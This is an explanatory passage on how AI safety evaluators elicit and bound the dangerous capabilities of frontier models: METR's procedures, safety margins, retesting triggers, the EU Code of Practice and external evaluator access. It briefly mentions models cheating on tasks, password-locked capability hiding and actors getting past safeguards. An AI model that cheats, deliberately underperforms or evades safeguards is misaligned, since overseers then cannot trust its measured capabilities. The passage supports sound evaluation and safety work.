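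METR makes a similar point in its 2024 elicitation guidelines, with the example of another team that tries 100 strategies and gets a large gain from one of them within a week. It asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement, not to rule out such a gain. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them.

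To go beyond a lower bound, an evaluator has to assume something about the methods nobody has tried.

### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines are meant to help evaluators measure what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work themselves. METR assumes that the way a run fails shows how easily someone could fix the failure.

1. **Do the basic elicitation.** Fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent. Give it a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage long tasks.
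2. **Improve the agent on development tasks.** Find the most important causes of failure, fix them and repeat. Stop when the spurious failures are gone and the team has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing.
3. **Run the test tasks.** Read every failed run and write down why it failed.
4. **Sort the failures** into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.
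5. **Correct the score.** For a spurious failure, fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and let it continue, or count it as a success. Leave real failures as failures. Trade-offs can go either way, but the evaluator has to try to fix them on the development tasks before counting them as real.
6. **Look for warning signs.** If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, for example, the task may be ambiguous or reward lucky guesses.

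A failure is spurious if a bug fix, a little training data or a small change to the scaffold would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any task. Examples include refusals on ethical grounds and a program error that cuts off the task instructions. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot such failures. They also tend to go in one direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, training could correct the habit, but if it errs in both directions, it probably has poor judgement, which is a real failure.

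Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the fix might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could let mistakes through on other tasks.

### An estimate of 40%, 55% or 65%

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, fails spuriously in 15, fails because of trade-offs in 10 and has real failures in the other 35.

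| Runs counted as successes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Actual successes | 40% |
| Actual successes and spurious failures | 55% |
| Actual successes, spurious failures and trade-offs | 65% |

Counting a spurious failure as a success assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong. A run that stopped at a formatting error might have hit a real difficulty later. If only 60% of the repaired runs succeeded, the two higher estimates would fall to 49% and 55%. Rerunning the tasks avoids this assumption but costs more.

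The 65% estimate also may not be achievable by any single agent, because the ten trade-offs may need ten different fixes, some of which conflict. This matters more for a customer who wants one agent for many jobs than for an attacker with a single target, who can adjust the agent for that target and ignore what happens on other tasks.

None of the three figures is an upper bound. The 35 real failures are the ones the evaluator sees no easy way to fix, but another team might find one.

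Sorting mistakes can move the estimate either way. If five of the failures judged real were actually spurious, the middle estimate should be 60%, and if five of those judged spurious were real, it should be 50%. Even if reviewers are equally likely to mislabel either kind of failure, their errors may not cancel out. If they mislabel a tenth of the 35 real failures and a tenth of the 15 spurious ones, they will count 17 as spurious on average, and the estimate will be 57% instead of 55%. METR notes in an overview of its evaluation resources that the method can also miss fixable limitations that never show up as a specific failure.

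Overfitting to the development tasks can also distort the result. A browser tool with special rules for three websites will do well on development tasks that use those sites, but the rules may make it fail on other pages in the test. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign, and suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. Evaluators make some corrections using the test tasks themselves. This is reasonable for spurious failures, because the fixes should work everywhere, but adjusting trade-offs this way can amount to tuning the agent to the test.

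When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way. Nor had it confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct or that they respond to further work as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Evaluators could test the procedure by running it on a password-locked model, whose full ability they already know. The method also takes a lot of labour, and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete it within a month.

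### o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for about ten days when it evaluated the model in 2024. A small amount of work on the scaffold produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The model's reasoning and planning also seemed strong. METR said that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities in the time it had.

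A high rate of fixable failures makes the estimate much less certain. If the 100 runs in the invented example had included 40 successes, 45 apparently spurious failures and 15 real ones, the estimate could be anything from 40% to 85%, depending on how many of the repaired runs would succeed. The evaluator would have to make the repairs to narrow that range, because more test runs wouldn't do it.

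In November 2025, METR was more confident about another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it had only about two weeks. A possible bug even forced it to repeat its main tests late in that period. METR reports a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and several checks on whether better elicitation would have changed the result:

- OpenAI's Codex and a simple scaffold that summarised long histories both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. The estimated horizon in Codex was under an hour, though METR had to use a somewhat different set of tasks.
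- METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million.
- Staff read many failed runs of an earlier version and found seven faulty tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR warns that the last check is biased, because staff looked for faults only in failed runs and would have missed faults that let an agent succeed. Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the correction hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

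METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's statements that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. A developer is well placed to know about such techniques, but it can't report one that nobody has discovered.

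METR also knew more about this kind of model than it had known about o1-preview. It had already tested GPT-5, and the new result fitted the trend across earlier models. It also only had to judge whether it had underestimated the model by enough to change its view of the risk, which is less demanding than setting a tight upper bound on capability. Its threshold for concern was far above the measured horizon. Even after METR removed the seven tasks and counted runs in which the model cheated as successes, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes.

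### Curves of score against effort

An evaluator can also record how the score rises as the team puts in more work, and extend the curve. This assumes that later improvements will follow the same pattern as earlier ones.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks after one engineer-week of elicitation, 45 after two and 49 after four. The first doubling of effort added 5 points and the second added 4, which is 80% as much. If each further doubling added 80% of the one before, the score would approach

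$$49+4\,(0.8+0.8^2+\dots)=49+16=65\%.$$

If the third score had been 48, the second doubling would have added 3 points, or 60% of the first doubling's gain, and the same calculation would give a limit of 52.5%. A difference of one solved task out of a hundred would thus reduce the estimated gap from 16 points to 4.5. The original three scores would also fit well to a curve with no limit that adds about 4.5 points with every doubling.

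Extrapolating from past results can miss gains from new elicitation methods. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studied InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. With the original agent design, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 exercises with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. Extending that curve would have estimated only the value of more attempts with the same design. The team instead gave the agent its full history, more tools and more turns, and had it write down its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. GPT-4o then solved 79 exercises within five attempts.

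Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, extrapolate the score of the best possible prompt more formally. They break prompts into short pieces of text, called units, that each improve performance. They find units by searching the web, by asking a language model and by taking apart prompts from an existing optimiser. They then estimate how many units they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in a new catch have been caught before, few remain unseen. For $S$ distinct units, of which $f_1$ turned up once and $f_2$ turned up twice, the estimated total is

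$$\hat N=S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}.$$

With 60 units found, 20 of them seen once and 10 seen twice, the formula gives a total of about 77, so roughly 17 are still missing. The last step is to fit a curve to the score as the number of units grows and extend it from 60 to 77.

When Spangher and colleagues stopped partway through their searches and predicted the remaining improvement, the error was about 5%. This is good evidence that the method can predict what more of the same search would find. As they acknowledge, it can't show what a different search would find. Their units exclude changes that don't break down into separate pieces, such as a prompt's overall tone, and the curves they fit have to level off. The formula also tends to underestimate the total, and a rare unit could be unusually valuable. The method would be even harder to apply to an agent's scaffold, because the scaffold's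 parts interact and there is no obvious list of units to count.

### A second team or a public competition

A second team can test whether the first one missed something by trying to get a higher score from the same model on the same tasks. METR recommends this as a check on an evaluator's claim that no easy improvement remains. If the second team scores higher, and its score holds up on new tasks, the difference measures part of the capability the first team failed to elicit. A failure to improve the score is informative only if the second team was skilled, had enough time and worked independently. Two teams that read the same papers and start from the same open-source scaffold will probably miss the same things.

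A public competition extends this to many teams at once. In 2025, Palisade Research, which ran the InterCode-CTF experiment, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents and offered $7,500 in prizes. The first, described in Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), gave AI and human teams 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AI teams ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams. In the second competition, they ranked in the top 10% of about 8,000 teams.

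According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, Palisade argues that competitions should supplement standard benchmarks, which often underestimate what AI systems can do because their methods are limited. The results support the narrower claim that outsiders can build strong hacking agents quickly and for little prize money. They don't measure an elicitation gap, because the agents were ranked against human teams rather than compared with an evaluator's score for the same model. Organisers could measure the gap by having every entrant use the same model, testing that model beforehand in the evaluator's harness, and rerunning the winning agent on fresh tasks.

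Competitions also draw only on people who want to enter, and someone with a valuable method may prefer to keep it secret, especially if the prize is small. A company may not want to give the public access to an unreleased model or to tasks about building weapons, so the highest-stakes evaluations may be the hardest to open to competitors.

### Looking back at older models

Once a model has been available for a year or two, an evaluator can compare its first scores with the best anyone has achieved since. The difference measures how much capability the first evaluations missed, which could only be guessed before. The best score so far may still be below the model's limit.

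Published scores are not always comparable. On InterCode-CTF, Google DeepMind reported 29% for Gemini 1.0 in 2024, a second team later reported 72%, and Turtayev and colleagues then reached 95%. The models changed between these results. Turtayev and colleagues used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan, and allowed five attempts per exercise. The exercises also differed. The second team's 72% was out of 100 exercises, while Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 that they judged unusable, mostly because an internet resource was no longer available. If the second team had solved none of those 15, its score on the remaining exercises would have been 85%.

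The results for GPT-4o alone give a cleaner comparison.

| Agent | Attempts | Exercises solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Original design | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Improved design, with GPT-4o also writing the plan | 5 | 79 (93%) |

The new design solved 36 more exercises than the old one even with half as many attempts, so retries can't explain the difference. Memorized answers might explain a little of it. When the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises, it got nine right, although seven of those seemed very easy. Even if GPT-4o had known all nine answers from training, it would still have solved at least 70 of the other 76.

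A comparison of results over time can mix the effects of several changes. In a study by the research organisation RAND, people struggled with a set of hacking challenges even with help from AI, and almost never solved the hardest. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude models in Claude Code, which solved each in under an hour. The models were newer, the harness was different, and the agent now did most of the work itself. The result shows how much more people could do with AI by 2026, but not how much capability the earlier study had failed to elicit from the older models.

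Failed attempts to beat an old score often go unpublished, so an average of published cases would probably overestimate the usual gap. An evaluator can avoid this bias by recording an estimate for every model at release and checking every estimate later. If later teams beat the estimate for half of the models, the evaluator should raise future estimates. This correction assumes that new models have about as much unelicited capability as old ones did.

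### Forecasts from weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues fitted separate forecasts for weakly and strongly elicited models, which gives an estimate of the gap for models that don't exist yet. They first fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score:

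$$z=c\,t+d,\qquad y=\sigma(e\,z+f),$$

where $t$ is the release date, $z$ the rating and $y$ the score. For the weak forecast, the second step used only results from their own simple scaffold. For the strong forecast, they added the best public results. The strong curve therefore also includes weakly elicited scores, which may pull it down.

The method was tested on 38 models by fitting it to older ones and predicting the scores of newer ones. For the leading models, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. These tests used benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where models answer questions without a scaffold, so they are evidence that the method can predict scores from release dates, but not that it can predict the difference between weak and strong elicitation.

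The shape of the curves also makes the gap shrink as scores approach 100%. The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, 54% with weaker elicitation and 87% with stronger elicitation, are 1.74 apart in log-odds. If that distance stayed the same, the stronger score would be 98% when the weaker score reached 90%. The gap would have fallen from 33 points to 8, even though elicitation was as effective as before.

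Pimpale and colleagues' weak forecast already looks too low. In 2026, GPT-5.4 reached 75.2% in Lin and colleagues' simple starting harness, a level the Pimpale forecast predicted only around December 2026. The comparison isn't exact because the weak scaffold stopped after 50 messages. But Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted them mostly to models that predated training to reason at length.

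The forecasts were also uncertain from the start. With strong elicitation, the 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Pimpale and colleagues had no strongly elicited results for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and their interval for matching human experts on it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How far published evaluations trail the frontier

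Readers of academic papers can also underestimate current AI systems because many papers test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates, and 18,574 met their criteria. They could analyse the full text of 4,766 of these.

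One study compared the best model in each paper it reviewed with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

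The estimated lag depends heavily on the test date, which only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median lag to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be unusual, since researchers who report the date may also choose models more carefully. But the models they tested still trailed the frontier, so the assumed dates can't be the only cause of the lag.

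This lag between models is separate from an elicitation gap, which is the difference between two scores for the same model. Suppose a paper reports that an old model scores 30% with a bare prompt. In a good harness, that model could score 45%, and the newest model scores 80%. The elicitation gap is 15 points, and the other 35 points of the difference come from using an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor's index would show the same lag even if researchers had elicited the old model perfectly.

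The audit provides less information about elicitation itself. Of the full-text papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. When a paper omits these settings, readers can't judge whether the elicitation was weak. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many results would change with a newer model or a better harness.

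Gringras and Salahshoor do give one illustration of how such shortcomings could add up. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, apply nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and the scaffold, and arrive at 9.9%. Most of that drop can't count as an elicitation gap for Opus 4.6, because four of the nine steps also switch to a different model. Those four alone would reduce the score to about 29% of its starting value, while the other five alone would reduce it to about 42%. For six of the nine steps, they also estimated the reduction from related comparisons rather than measuring it directly on the benchmark.

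## How much elicitation a safety judgement needs

A release decision depends on what particular actors could get the model to do with their skills, money and time, not on the model's absolute limit. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly frame their tests this way because searching for an absolute limit takes more and more compute and experiments with scaffolds.

### One score and three actors

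In an invented example, a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks with a good harness, one attempt per task and its safeguards switched off. The developer wants stronger protections in place before anyone who might misuse the model can get it to solve 60.

An ordinary user has the chat app, a free weekend and no experience of hacking. They have to copy commands and error messages by hand, and the safeguards block some of their requests. To estimate this user's score, the evaluator can take prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced people, as the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests. Suppose the model solves 20 tasks with these prompts.

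A well-funded group has five engineers, three months, $100,000 and access to the model's API, and it has found a way past the safeguards. The group can afford to try every task ten times, which costs $10,000 at $10 an attempt. The evaluator also tries every task ten times and gets a score of 57%. Three months of scaffold work typically raised older models' scores by about 7 points, so the evaluator estimates that the group would score 64%.

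Someone who holds the weights can do all of this and also retrain the model, and the developer can't revoke their access. The evaluator's fine-tuning brings the score to 70%. Adding 10 percentage points for methods people may discover over the next two years gives 80%.

| Actor | Estimated score | Gap from the measured 45% | Compared with the 60% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 20% | −25 points | Below |
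| Well-funded group | 64% | 19 points | Above |
| Holder of the weights | 80% | 35 points | Above |

The same test result is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is also a reason to strengthen protections on the API and not to publish the weights. It doesn't show that the chat app is safe for everyone. The well-funded group can open an account too, so the developer has to plan for the most capable actor who can get access.

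An average over 100 tasks can also understate the danger from a group with a single target. If the group spends the whole $100,000 on one network, it can afford 10,000 attempts.

### A standard that changes over time

An actor's success rate may change even though the model's weights stay the same. If the well-funded group publishes its scaffold as a ready-made program, the ordinary user might go from 20% to 55% without learning anything about hacking. Goemans and colleagues therefore argue for an elicitation standard that changes with the available methods.

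Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new ways to improve models, then retest released models with those methods. Developers could also forecast the gains. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for extra computation, where researchers are starting to find regular relationships between computation and performance, while gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. They accept that forecasts can't yet carry much weight in safety decisions, and that developers may not anticipate everything users will do.

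A changing standard also makes it harder to hold a developer to its commitments, because the developer can claim that nobody could have foreseen a new method. One solution could be to fix the actor's resources in advance but not the methods. For example, a developer could promise to test what five engineers could achieve in three months with $100,000 and the best tools available on the test date. Outsiders could then check whether it had kept that promise.

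### The AI Security Institute's protocol

An actor's budget says how much effort to simulate, but not how to run the experiments. The AI Security Institute standardised its own practices over two months because elicitation methods were often inconsistent and worked poorly on other models and tasks. Applied to the hacking tasks, the main items on its checklist would look something like this:

1. **Set a baseline.** Run the model in a plain scaffold with one attempt per task, so that every later gain has a clear starting point.
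2. **Choose the type of analysis.** Decide, for example, whether to compare two scaffolds on the same tasks or estimate one final score.
3. **Run a pilot.** Try a few tasks first to catch broken graders and missing tools before paying for the full experiment.
4. **Separate the data.** Keep the final test tasks away from anyone adjusting the harness.
5. **Elicit.** Fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help.
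6. **Report what failed as well as what worked.** This saves colleagues from repeating the same attempts.

Negative results also matter for forecasts. Suppose a team tries 20 techniques, of which three add 6 points each and 17 add nothing. Someone who sees only the successes will expect the next technique to add 6 points, but the average over all 20 is 0.9 points.

The Institute treats the more creative parts of the work as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. It also uses the experiments to model different attackers. An attacker's knowledge of the subject matters partly because it helps them judge whether the model's answers are good.

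*Best Practice* (2026) gives more specific advice on separating the data. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain, Japan and the United States. As a starting point, it recommends two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It also advises evaluators to record what they changed each time, why, and what effect it had, and to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a company that hosts the model may be running a degraded copy.

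These proportions can leave too few tasks for a safety judgement. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final test. If the model solves 11 of the 24, its score is 46%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%. The interval includes the 60% limit even before the evaluator allows for any further elicitation. The Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage of tasks it contains. An evaluator with a small collection may do better to tune on fewer tasks and keep more for the test.

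### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured score and the level that would be dangerous. It has to cover measurement error, elicitation techniques the evaluator missed, and improvements that people may discover before the next test.

METR explains how to build such an allowance into a decision in its example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level takes four times as long, up to level 6 at 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get $L$. The score in hours is then

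$$H=\frac{4^L}{60}.$$

An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at levels 0 to 4, and on none above that, has an $L$ of 3.34 and a score of 1.7 hours. (METR's later time horizons are calculated differently, using a fitted curve.) The evaluator adjusts this score for whatever could happen after the decision, such as several months of elicitation by others, then compares the result with a threshold.

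Suppose the threshold is 16 hours, which is 3.2 doublings above 1.7 hours. The margin might be used up as follows.

| Part of the margin | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Distance from 1.7 to 16 hours | 3.2 |
| Sampling error, if the upper end of the interval is twice the estimate | −1.0 |
| A better harness that the relevant actor could build now | −1.0 |
| Left for methods discovered later | 1.2 |

If new methods double this model's score every six months, the remaining margin will last about seven months. With a month set aside for testing, the developer should start the next test within six months. If the actor could already double the score twice with a better harness, rather than once, the margin would last only about six weeks. The estimate of how much elicitation the test missed can therefore matter more than the forecast of how quickly methods will improve.

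The six-month doubling time in this example has to come from repeated tests of the same model, because the trend across new models also includes improvements in the models themselves.

A developer can base the margin on its record with earlier models. Suppose it knows how much each of ten earlier models' scores rose in the year after release. If the new model is similar to the old ones, its rise is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all eleven. A margin equal to the largest past rise would then have a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being too small. To reduce that chance to 1% without further assumptions, the developer would need records for 99 models. Real records are much shorter, so any claim that a margin is almost certainly large enough depends heavily on judgement.

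METR also has a rule for sampling error. If a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold, the developer should either run more tests or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that keeps testing until the result is favourable must correct for the repeated testing.

METR proposed only one limit, which it called very conservative: a score below one hour would make a substantial risk of catastrophe (over 0.1%) unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. Leading models have probably exceeded it, since METR's separate measure put GPT-5's time horizon above two hours. For these models, a developer has to justify a higher threshold with evidence about how an attack would work and which abilities it would require.

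### Triggers for a new test

A single discovery can use up the margin before the next scheduled test, so a fixed date isn't enough. The AI Security Institute lists changes that could justify testing again. The developer might connect the model to web search, lengthen its context window or open a fine-tuning API, and outsiders might develop new agent frameworks or find new ways around safeguards.

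A developer can turn these into specific triggers. In the hacking example, it could promise to retest whenever a public result for the same model on the same kind of task exceeds the developer's estimate by 5 points. It could also retest if the price of running the model halves, since an actor with a fixed budget could then make twice as many attempts.

Not every trigger needs a full investigation. The Institute describes three tiers of testing, which it calls a work in progress. Automated tests take up to two weeks including reporting, tests with some manual elicitation take one to two weeks, and work with extensive expert effort can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier leads to testing in the next. But the less intensive tests use little elicitation, so they may miss the improvement that prompted them. If a new scaffold is the trigger, even the quickest test should use that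 scaffold.

When a score crosses a threshold, METR thinks the developer should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protections against a risk that may not exist. It also warns that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants. METR therefore wants independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine the new tests.

### The EU Code and other published standards

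Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to using safety margins. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk and take account of under-elicitation, later improvements in capability, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and the possibility that safeguards fail. Companies must report the margin to the European AI Office, along with how they elicited the model, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

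*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, summarises the elicitation rules, which are in an appendix, as requiring at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results with five attempts in some weapons-related tests. This is evidence of how Anthropic tested one model, and it doesn't commit the company to testing the next one the same way.

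The main published standards differ in what they specify.

| Subject | European Commission's Code | METR's example protocol | AI Security Institute's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One example of an elicitation method | Part of normal elicitation, with an allowance for training by others if the weights become public | One of several methods |
| Scaffolding | Should match the model's expected use | Improve it on development tasks | Build it to explore what the model can do |
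| Misuse actors | Match their ability to elicit | Ask whether another team could quickly and predictably do better | Simulate their experience, and do more if they have more resources |
| Retesting | Lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses | Allow for future gains in the score | Test again after major changes to the system or outside discoveries |

Only the Code creates commitments for companies, and signing it is voluntary. It gives no figures for an attacker's budget or the size of a margin, so two companies could comply with very different amounts of work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the Code into practice, but METR doesn't believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

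The Code could become more specific over time. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the experts who led the drafting call for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. But elicitation methods can change several times between reviews, so the Code uses phrases like "state of the art" instead of listing required techniques.

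### Access for external evaluators

Outside evaluators can't simulate an actor who has more access to the model than they do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It then combines these into three levels of access.

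| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, including versions without refusal training and with safety filters off, and reading its reasoning | System prompt and brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and seeing the probabilities of output tokens | Detailed descriptions of the company's testing methods | At least 20 business days |
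| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity and training with a custom objective | Scaffold design and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Token probabilities can make a short test more precise. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can read off the 30% after one query. Without that access, they need many answers to estimate it, because each answer is only right or wrong. Reading off the probability works only when the model answers immediately, because written reasoning can differ from run to run.

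Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a release depends on the results. The choice should also depend on how the company will release the model. AL1 is enough to simulate the ordinary user. If the company sells fine-tuning through its API, evaluators need at least AL2 to simulate the well-funded group. Only AL3 comes close to what someone with the weights could do.

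Evaluators often run out of time before anything else. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, they can try standard prompts but usually can't build a new scaffold or repeat failed tests. More information is of little use without time to read it. But with longer tests, the company may change the model before they finish.

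More access also creates security risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and the evaluators' fine-tuning data could help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's permissions and logging their activity. They consider AL2 feasible now, but evaluators have not yet tried full access to the internals of closed models. Their claim that AL1 is the minimum under the Code depends on their reading of the word "appropriate", which others may not share.

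The Code also requires companies that have released a model to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are as safe as an accepted reference model are exempt.

### Too little and too much elicitation

If evaluators elicit too little of a model's capability, a company may release a dangerous model without adequate protections. The company can later restrict an API but can't recall published weights, so a decision to publish weights justifies a larger safety margin and more testing.

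Too much elicitation wastes money as well as the evaluators' time (METR designed its protocol for a budget of a few million dollars), and every extra week can delay a useful product. It can also cause a false alarm, either because the testers had far more skill and time than the relevant actor or because they tuned the harness on the test tasks. Repeated false alarms could make a company less willing to act on a real warning.

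The evaluator could in principle stop when another round costs more than it is expected to save. If $p$ is the chance that the round reveals a real danger, $D$ the harm this would prevent, $q$ the chance of a false alarm, $F$ its cost and $C$ the cost of the round, then more elicitation is worthwhile while

$$pD>C+qF.$$

Suppose a round of elicitation costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm that costs $20 million. Its expected cost is $5 million. If the round has a 4% chance of preventing $200 million of harm, its expected benefit is $8 million and it should go ahead. If earlier rounds have reduced that chance to 2%, the expected benefit is $4 million, which is less than the expected cost.

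The formula is little help when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because a large enough $D$ justifies testing forever. A developer then needs a limit on acceptable risk. METR gives the example of a company keeping its lifetime risk of causing a catastrophe below 1%, which might allow less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale.

Elicitation can also create some of the danger it measures. If evaluators publish a scaffold that raises hacking scores by 15 points, other evaluators can see that their own estimates are too low, but attackers can use the scaffold too. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the score, the actor they simulated and the effort they spent, and sharing the scaffold only with developers and other trusted testers. Outsiders then can't reproduce the result, so at least one independent team should have access to the full method. Secrecy also protects only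 for a while, because someone else may find the same improvement. Once that happens, the developer's safety margin has to cover what attackers can do with it.
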